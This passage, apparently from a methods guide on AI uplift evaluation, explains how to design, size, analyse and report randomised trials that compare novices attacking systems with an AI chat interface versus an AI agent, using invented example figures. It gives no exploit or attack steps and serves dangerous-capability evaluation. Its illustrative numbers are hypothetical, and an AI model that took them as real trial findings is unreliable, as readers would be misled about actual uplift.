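The same column has to apply to both arms. Comparing a chat arm under typical elicitation with an agent arm under upper-bound elicitation introduces the bias shown in the second row of the first table. A trial of the interface effect should use the same reasoning setting in both arms instead of each product's default, even when everything else is typical.

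Randomising participants to both an interface and a level of preparation is the most direct way to estimate the agent's advantage for typical and fully prepared users. Suppose chat users succeed 22% of the time with a normal introduction and 40% after full preparation, while agent users succeed 50% and 60%. The agent's advantage falls from 28 percentage points to 20. This would suggest that an agent partly makes up for a lack of AI skill, and that its lead may shrink as people improve. A trial of typical use alone would miss this, and a trial of prepared users alone would understate how much agents help beginners now.

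Running every combination takes more participants. A smaller design randomises ordinary participants to estimate the effect of typical use, then uses a few trained operators to explore the upper bound. The small group can show that better results are possible, but it gives only a rough success rate. The operators should be security novices who have learned to use AI well, because professional hackers' own expertise would affect the estimate.

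Testing the same people before and after training is riskier because their second attempt benefits from practice as well as the lessons, even if the challenges are new. A comparison group retested without training would separate the two effects, but it would remove much of the saving from reusing participants.

### Equalising elicitation in practice

For an upper-bound estimate, researchers can train all participants on both interfaces before assigning them to arms. Because nobody knows yet which interface each participant will use, differences in teaching can't favour one arm. For a typical-use estimate, a short introduction of the same length for both arms is more realistic, even if it leaves agent users less fluent than chat users.

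Because equal training time doesn't guarantee equal skill, researchers can let people practise until they complete a simple exercise, such as finding a file on a practice machine and interrupting a command that hangs. This exercise should come before random assignment. If researchers assign people first and then remove those who fail, the arm with the harder interface loses more of its weakest participants, which makes that interface look better than it is.

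The research team's effort also needs a limit, perhaps 20 staff hours per arm for tuning prompts, settings and instructions, all on practice challenges that don't appear in the trial. In the chat arm, this time could go into the system prompt, the length of answers and a template that reminds participants to paste full error messages. McCaslin and colleagues also advise testing any custom interface thoroughly, because people use an AI tool more when it is easy and pleasant. A neglected chat page would widen the chat gap by discouraging participants from using the model.

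Equal hours can still leave unequal gaps. Suppose the success rate on practice challenges develops as follows.

| Staff hours spent on tuning | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat arm | 20% | 30% | 38% |
| Agent arm | 50% | 56% | 57% |

The last ten hours added 8 points in the chat arm and 1 in the agent arm. If these gains exceed the variation between repeated runs, the chat arm probably has more left to gain, and the team should keep tuning it for an upper-bound estimate. If the budget has run out, the report can include this table to show which arm is further from its limit.

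Researchers can also check elicitation by running the model without participants. This is simple for the agent, which can work from a standard written goal. In the chat arm, a staff member can operate the model mechanically, pasting in the full task and all output, running every suggested command unchanged and asking the model to continue when it stops. Both runs need the same challenges, budgets and safeguards as the trial.

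Suppose the agent solves 50% of the challenges alone and participants using it solve 45%. With chat, the mechanical operator solves 45% and participants solve 25%. The agent gap is then at least 5 points and the chat gap at least 20, apart from chance. Subtracting one from the other isn't a reliable way to correct the result, because both figures are minimums. If the true gaps were 30 points for the agent and 25 for chat, the bias would be −5 points, not the +15 that subtraction gives. If participants do better than the model alone, researchers can't tell from the run how large the gap is, since the model might have been able to help them even more.

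To compare refusals before the trial, the team can collect requests from the pilot and send each one several times through the chat product, the API and the coding agent. It can then vary the wording, system prompt and account type one at a time. The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to serve the model to both arms through the same API and account, with the same statement of permission in both system prompts. A trial of commercial products can't do this, so any difference in refusals is part of what it measures.

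During the trial, software should log each refusal, the request that triggered it, what the participant or agent did next and how long it took to resume work. Participants' comments aren't a reliable substitute, because people can meet a refusal without mentioning it. In the biology trial, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards in their written responses. When language models coded these responses, they marked refusals for 25% of the group with AI, but also for 22% of the control group, who had no AI to refuse them.

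The log should include answers that avoid the question without refusing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but misleading answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a refusal is easy to recognise and prompts people to look for another route. Staff who don't know the final outcome can review a sample of failed exchanges from both arms and mark the answers that left out the requested step.

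With such a log, researchers can judge how much refusals might have affected the result. If 10 of 45 chat participants never got past a refusal and all of them failed, the success rate in the chat arm could have been up to 22 points higher without those refusals. Participants who got past a refusal but then ran out of time could add to that figure. McCaslin and colleagues ask that reports on models include this kind of information, such as the number of test items on which refusals occurred. In a trial with two AI arms, readers need it separately for each arm.

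## Designing, sizing and reporting a trial that holds the model fixed

Even when the arms match in permissions, budget and elicitation, researchers still have to decide which combinations of model and interface to test and how many people to recruit. They usually hold the model fixed by using one *pinned version* in every AI arm, an exact release that the provider promises not to change.

A provider may still withdraw that release during a trial, so the arms should run at the same time. *Blocked randomisation* assigns people in small batches, for example two to chat and two to the agent in every four, so that both arms fill up at the same rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it for trials with fewer than 500 participants, separately within each skill level. Sending the model the same few test prompts every morning can also reveal unannounced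 changes.

### Two programming studies

No known hacking trial randomly assigns people to chat or an agent with the same model. The closest studies come from software development. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs commands itself, in random order. All the students used Copilot every week, and none had used a coding agent. They produced correct solutions 25% of the time with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = 0.02).

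OpenHands always ran Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose between several models, including Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, so the model was not held fixed. Chen and colleagues considered these models similarly proficient, so the choice may not have mattered much. OpenHands also ran in a ready-made web application, whereas Copilot users had to set up their own machines, which took one of them about eight minutes. Copilot's chat panel had an agent mode too, so the Copilot condition may not have been pure chat. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

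With 20 people, the 35-point difference has a rough 95% confidence interval of 6 to 64 points. The researchers reported that effort fell from 25.1 minutes to 12.5, but for Copilot they counted the whole session, and for the agent only the time people spent reviewing its work and writing instructions. Including the agent's own working time brings its total to 27.9 minutes. Someone with a fixed number of hours to attack a system would have saved no time unless they did something else while the agent worked.

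*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, GPT-4.1, in both arms. It randomly assigned computer science students to an agent or a chatbot, asked them to build a variant of tic-tac-toe, and analysed the results of 54. Agent users finished faster and more accurately. But the chatbot couldn't see the user's code, helped only with syntax, and gave at most five lines of code at a time. These limits suited the study, which asked whether people understand code better when they write it themselves. In an uplift trial, they would create a large elicitation gap in the chat arm.

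In the same study, students who scored higher on a web programming test did better with the chatbot, but not with the agent, where nearly everyone did well. If hacking follows the same pattern, the agent's advantage will be largest among the least skilled participants, so the result will depend heavily on whom the researchers recruit.

### How many people a comparison needs

The standard formula for the number of people per arm is

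n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To distinguish 30% from 50%, a trial needs

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 ≈ 90.3,

or 91 people per arm and 182 in total. Two groups of 78, roughly the split in RAND's trial, can detect a difference of about 22 points from the same starting rate. Within one skill tier, with about 39 people per group, the difference has to be about 30 points.

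Many uplift trials are smaller than this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including one with 8 participants and one with 30 experts in three arms. With ten people per arm and a success-or-failure outcome, a trial could reliably detect only differences of about 50 percentage points or more. Graded scores can make small trials more informative.

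*Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, because early studies in a young field can set bad precedents. This raises the requirement from 91 to 154 people per arm. The paper also advises planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when no earlier estimates exist. A rise from 30% to 50% is about 0.41 on a comparable scale, so it is slightly optimistic. Detecting an effect of 0.3, equivalent to a rise from 30% to about 44%, would require nearly 300 people per arm at the stricter level. For the first hacking trial of this kind, 154 per arm is a sensible target. A team that can recruit only 91 per arm can still publish a useful estimate if it reports the confidence interval and calls the evidence suggestive.

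Giving each person several challenges reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion. With six challenges per person and a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same person, the requirement falls from 91 to

90.3 × (1 + 5 × 0.3) / 6 ≈ 38 people per arm.

The saving is smaller than sixfold because someone who solves one challenge is more likely to solve the next. Long attack chains take up a whole session, so this option suits only short challenges.

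Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference in the interface effect between two models, takes far more people than detecting an interface effect of the same size. Researchers estimate the interaction by subtracting one model's interface effect from the other's. Each effect uses only half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. Detecting a 20-point interaction therefore takes about four times the total for a 20-point interface effect, or 728 people. A 10-point interaction would take about 2,900, but larger interactions need far fewer. In the invented example where success rates were 10% and 25% with the old model and 30% and 80% with the new one, the 35-point interaction would need only 42 people per cell, or 168 in total.

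### Five designs in order of cost

The numbers in this table are for detecting a 20-point effect with 80% power at the 5% level, with one result per person and interface.

| Design | Participants | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running alone | None | What the model and scaffold achieve without a person | Doesn't measure uplift |
| Crossover | About 64 | Interface effect in the same people | People learn from the first interface |
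| Two arms, one model | 182 | Interface effect with that model | Doesn't show which part of the interface matters |
| Four arms from chat to agent | 364 | Effect of each added component | Each step is probably smaller than 20 points |
| 2×2 factorial | 728 for the interaction | Effects of model and interface, and their interaction | Needs the most people |

Every trial should include the agent running alone as a reference, because this costs little. If the agent alone solves a challenge in 48% of runs and 50% of novices using the agent solve it, novices add little on average. That average can't show whether some novices rescue failing runs while others interrupt good ones. Zhang and colleagues also compared participants with experts in their biology trial, and an expert group in a hacking trial would show how far novices with AI remain from skilled attackers.

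In a *crossover*, each person uses both interfaces on different but equally hard challenges. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the variation in skill. If each person's two results correlate at 0.3, 64 people give the same power as 182 split between two separate arms. Half should start with chat and half with the agent, and within each half the researchers should swap which challenge goes with which interface.

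However, people carry what they learned in the first session into the second. A general practice effect doesn't bias the comparison, because each interface comes second equally often, but unequal learning does. For example, 30% might succeed with chat and 50% with the agent in the first session, but watching the agent work might teach people enough to raise later chat success to 42%. If agent success stays at 50%, chat averages 36% over both sessions, and the agent's measured advantage shrinks from 20 points to 14. The researchers could analyze only the first session, but with 32 people per interface, the margin of error would be about ±24 points.

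The programming studies suggest that such learning occurs but is hard to predict. In the crossover by Chen and colleagues, the agent's benefit for correctness was similar whichever tool people used first, but its benefit for effort depended on the order. They suggest that even an agent that failed may have shown people how to approach the later Copilot task. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood their own code much less well than chatbot users, which suggests instead that people learn less from using an agent. A crossover is therefore better suited to a pilot than to the main trial with novices.

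Two arms that use the same pinned model version are the best basis for that trial. They measure the effect of the interface. Measuring uplift as well requires a control arm, which brings the total to 273 people if all three arms are the same size.

A series of arms can divide up the interface effect. An *intermediate arm* differs from each of its neighbours in one component only.

| Arm | What the model can run | What is new |
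|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Nothing | |
| Chat with a code sandbox | Scripts on a separate machine that can't reach the target | Running code |
| Chat with the agent's full tool set | Anything the agent can, but one command per message from the participant | Access to the workstation and test network |
| Agent | The same, without waiting for the participant | Continuing by itself |

The system prompt and context handling have to stay as similar as possible along the series, or a step will also include their effects. Commercial products rarely offer all four versions, so researchers will probably have to build them. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that this is feasible. It combined three levels of autonomy with three kinds of personalisation in an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, though it measured what participants thought of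 the agent rather than how well they performed.

The drawback is that a 20-point effect may split into small steps. If the four arms succeed at rates of 30%, 34%, 45% and 50%, the largest step is 11 points, and detecting it would take about 306 people per arm. Detecting the last step, from 45% to 50%, would take about 1,560 per arm. The size of each step also depends on the order in which researchers add the components. With three comparisons, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can reach about 14%.

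A team that can add only one intermediate arm should choose chat with the full tool set. This arm separates the effect of tool access from the effect of letting the model act without waiting for a person. Different safeguards control the two, since removing the shell limits tool access, while requiring a person to approve each command limits what the model can do on its own.

In the 2×2 factorial, participants get either an old or a new model, in either chat or an agent. This design can measure every estimand in the invented four-cell example. For the average interface effect across both models, 182 people are about as informative in four cells as in two arms, so a second model adds little to the required sample size if only that average matters. Estimating the effect reliably for each model separately requires the larger sample sizes. Both models must also work properly in both interfaces,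 because one faulty pairing would look like an interaction between model and interface.

### Running the full grid first and adding people later

Given the costs, researchers could first run every combination without participants, then test with participants only the few that matter to their decision.

A first stage might cover two models, the four interfaces in the series and 12 candidate challenges, with ten runs of each combination. These 960 runs would cost $3,840 at $4 each. In the second stage, paying 182 people $20 an hour for eight hours would cost $29,120. Paying the 728 people needed to detect a 20-point interaction would cost $116,480. Both second-stage totals exclude spending on staff and models.

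The repeated runs are worthwhile because they help separate a real fit between task, model and scaffold from chance variation. Hardy and colleagues couldn't do this with the leaderboard data they analysed, because few combinations had more than one run. Ten runs can distinguish a combination that always fails from one that often succeeds, although a 50% success rate over ten runs still has a margin of error of about ±31 percentage points.

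The team should write down its rule for choosing the second-stage cells before seeing the first-stage results. For example, if the old model solves 5% of the challenges as an agent and the new one solves 70%, a company deciding whether to release the new model can drop the old one and spend the money on larger arms.

It is fairer to choose challenges by how long human experts need to solve them, and to use the first stage only to remove those that are broken, impossible or trivial in every condition. Keeping only challenges that the agent often solves alone gives the agent arm a head start. Chen and colleagues did the reverse for some of their tasks, picking benchmark problems that OpenHands had failed to solve in an earlier evaluation. Both rules tie the trial's difficulty to one of the systems under comparison.

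The first stage can't measure the interface effect for people. In the chat conditions, something has to stand in for the participant, and a script that runs every suggested command and returns all the output is itself a simple agent. Novices may omit lines of output, get tired or give up, but the script won't reproduce this behaviour, so the measured difference between chat and agent will be small even if novices struggle with chat.

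The model effect can also change when people work with the agent. If the agent alone succeeds in 60% of runs with the old model and 80% with the new one, the difference is 20 points. If participants then turn half of the failures into successes, the rates rise to 80% and 90%, and the difference falls to 10 points. A trial sized to detect a 20-point difference would be far too small.

Language models that play the part of participants can help test the logging software, but they shouldn't be used to set the effect size. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared simulated customers with real people using a shopping assistant. The simulated customers usually reached the same decision about whether to buy, but they chose different products and wrote differently. Their first messages averaged 7.8 tokens, against 14.8 for people, yet the simulated customers wrote more in total. A simulated novice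 might similarly reach a realistic success rate for the wrong reasons, and the rate might not stay realistic with another interface.

### Analysing the results

The main analysis should keep all participants in the arm to which the researchers assigned them, whatever they went on to do, an approach called *intention to treat*. The contest that Xi and colleagues studied shows how excluding participants could change the result. Its main track had 38 teams, but the comparison of working modes covers only the 22 with at least one valid solve. If the other 16 had all worked in the human-in-the-loop mode, counting them as zeros would lower that mode's average from 2.7 challenges to 1.4. If they had all tried autonomous agents, it would lower the agent average from 5.5 to 0.6 and reverse the ranking of the two modes.

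Adjusting for something that happened after assignment causes a similar problem. Balepur and colleagues gave everyone a second task with only the chatbot, and those who had used the agent on the first task did slightly better. The difference reversed when the researchers controlled for accuracy on the first task. But the agent had raised that accuracy, so the adjusted comparison was no longer between randomly formed groups. In a hacking trial, researchers can safely adjust for a skills test taken before assignment, but not for the number of commands run or the time spent.

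Researchers should log whether participants used their assigned interface. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, finds that in most sessions the agent writes either all of the code or none of it. An agent arm could therefore contain some people who delegate everything and others who only ask questions. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests defining compliance in advance, for instance as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. For an agent, it may be better to define compliance as starting at least one run on the challenge, because taking over from the agent later is part of normal use.

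A secondary analysis can then estimate the effect on people who use the agent when they have it:

(difference in success rates) / (difference in the share who used an agent).

If the agent arm leads by 20 points, 90% of its members used the agent, and nobody in the chat arm used one, the estimated effect on those who used it is 20 / 0.9 ≈ 22 points. This assumes that being assigned to the agent changes nothing for people who never start it. The control arm needs monitoring too, since people told to work without AI may open a chatbot anyway. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly for this reason.

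When each person attempts several challenges, the results are not independent. The simplest solution is to calculate the share of challenges each person solved and compare the averages of these shares, so that each person counts once. A fuller analysis uses a *mixed model*, which allows for differences between people and between challenges:

log-odds of success for person i on challenge j = a + b × agentᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + wⱼ × agentᵢ.

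The variable agentᵢ is 1 in the agent arm and 0 in the chat arm, and b is the typical interface effect. The person's skill is uᵢ, the easiness of the challenge is vⱼ, and wⱼ is how much more or less the agent helps on that challenge than on others. Because b is in log-odds, researchers should convert the result to percentage points before reporting it.

The last term determines how far the result generalises. If the agent's advantage varies between challenges with a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial with six challenges has a margin of error of about ±16 points for challenges in general, even with unlimited participants. With 24 challenges, the margin falls to about ±6. Researchers can give each participant a random six of the 24. If they use only six in total, they should limit their claim to those six.

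Repeated runs of an agent alone need the same treatment. Sixty runs with a 50% success rate would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points if they were independent. But if the agent runs ten times on each of six challenges, always solving three and never solving the other three, there are only six independent results. The standard error of its estimated success rate on challenges in general is then about 20 points.

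### What to report for each arm

The 33 items in *Principles and Guidelines* make a good starting checklist, although nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. Some need adapting. Under item 14, for example, interfaces should be identical except for the AI assistance, which suits a comparison of AI with no AI. When a trial tests the interface itself, everything else, such as the workstation, the timer and the form for submitting flags, should be identical.

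Some information applies to the trial as a whole: the single main outcome, the registered plan and any departures from it, the rules for excluding people, and the funding, including free model access from an AI company. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They wrote this for benchmarks, but it applies easily to trials with people. They recommend giving details that could help attackers, such as working exploits, to an independent body and publishing a statement from that body.

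The table below is filled in for an invented trial in which novices had eight hours to complete one attack chain. The last column lists the matching guideline numbers. Rows without a number cover the model, its safeguards and its elicitation, which McCaslin and colleagues' checklist covers in more detail.

| Item | Control arm | Chat arm | Agent arm | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults without security training | Same | Same | 10, 20 |
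| Assigned / finished the session / analysed | 160 / 151 / 160 | 160 / 153 / 160 | 160 / 156 / 160 | 12, 31 |
| Model release and reasoning setting | None | Release of 14 August, high | Same | |
| Safeguards | None | Standard protections; prompt states permission to attack | Same | |
| Scaffold and context handling | None | Chat page 1.3, compaction on | Agent 2.6, compaction on | |
| Tools for the model | None | None | Shell, administrator rights, test network | 25 |
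| Participant's workstation | Kali image, software mirror, logged browser | Same | Same | 14 |
| Budget | 8 hours | 8 hours, $40 | 8 hours, $40, one run at a time | 25 |
| Reached the spending limit | Not applicable | 0 | 5 | |
| Training before assignment | 2 hours on both interfaces | Same | Same | 25 |
| Staff tuning, and gain from the last 10 hours | None | 20 hours, 2 points | 20 hours, 1 point | |
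| Followed the assignment | 158 with no sign of AI use | 157 used chat, none used an agent | 144 started the agent | 13 |
| Met a refusal / never got past it | Not applicable | 40 / 6 | 30 / 4 | |
| Environment failures | 5 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Completed the chain (95% confidence interval) | 24, or 15% (9% to 21%) | 48, or 30% (23% to 37%) | 80, or 50% (42% to 58%) | 2, 26 |

The uplift over the control arm is 15 points for chat (95% confidence interval 6 to 24) and 35 for the agent (25 to 45). With the same model in both arms, the agent leads chat by 20 points (9 to 31, p = 0.0003), which meets the stricter significance level. Readers can also use the table to test other explanations. For example, six chat users never got past a refusal. Even if all six had completed the chain, the agent would still lead by about 16 points.
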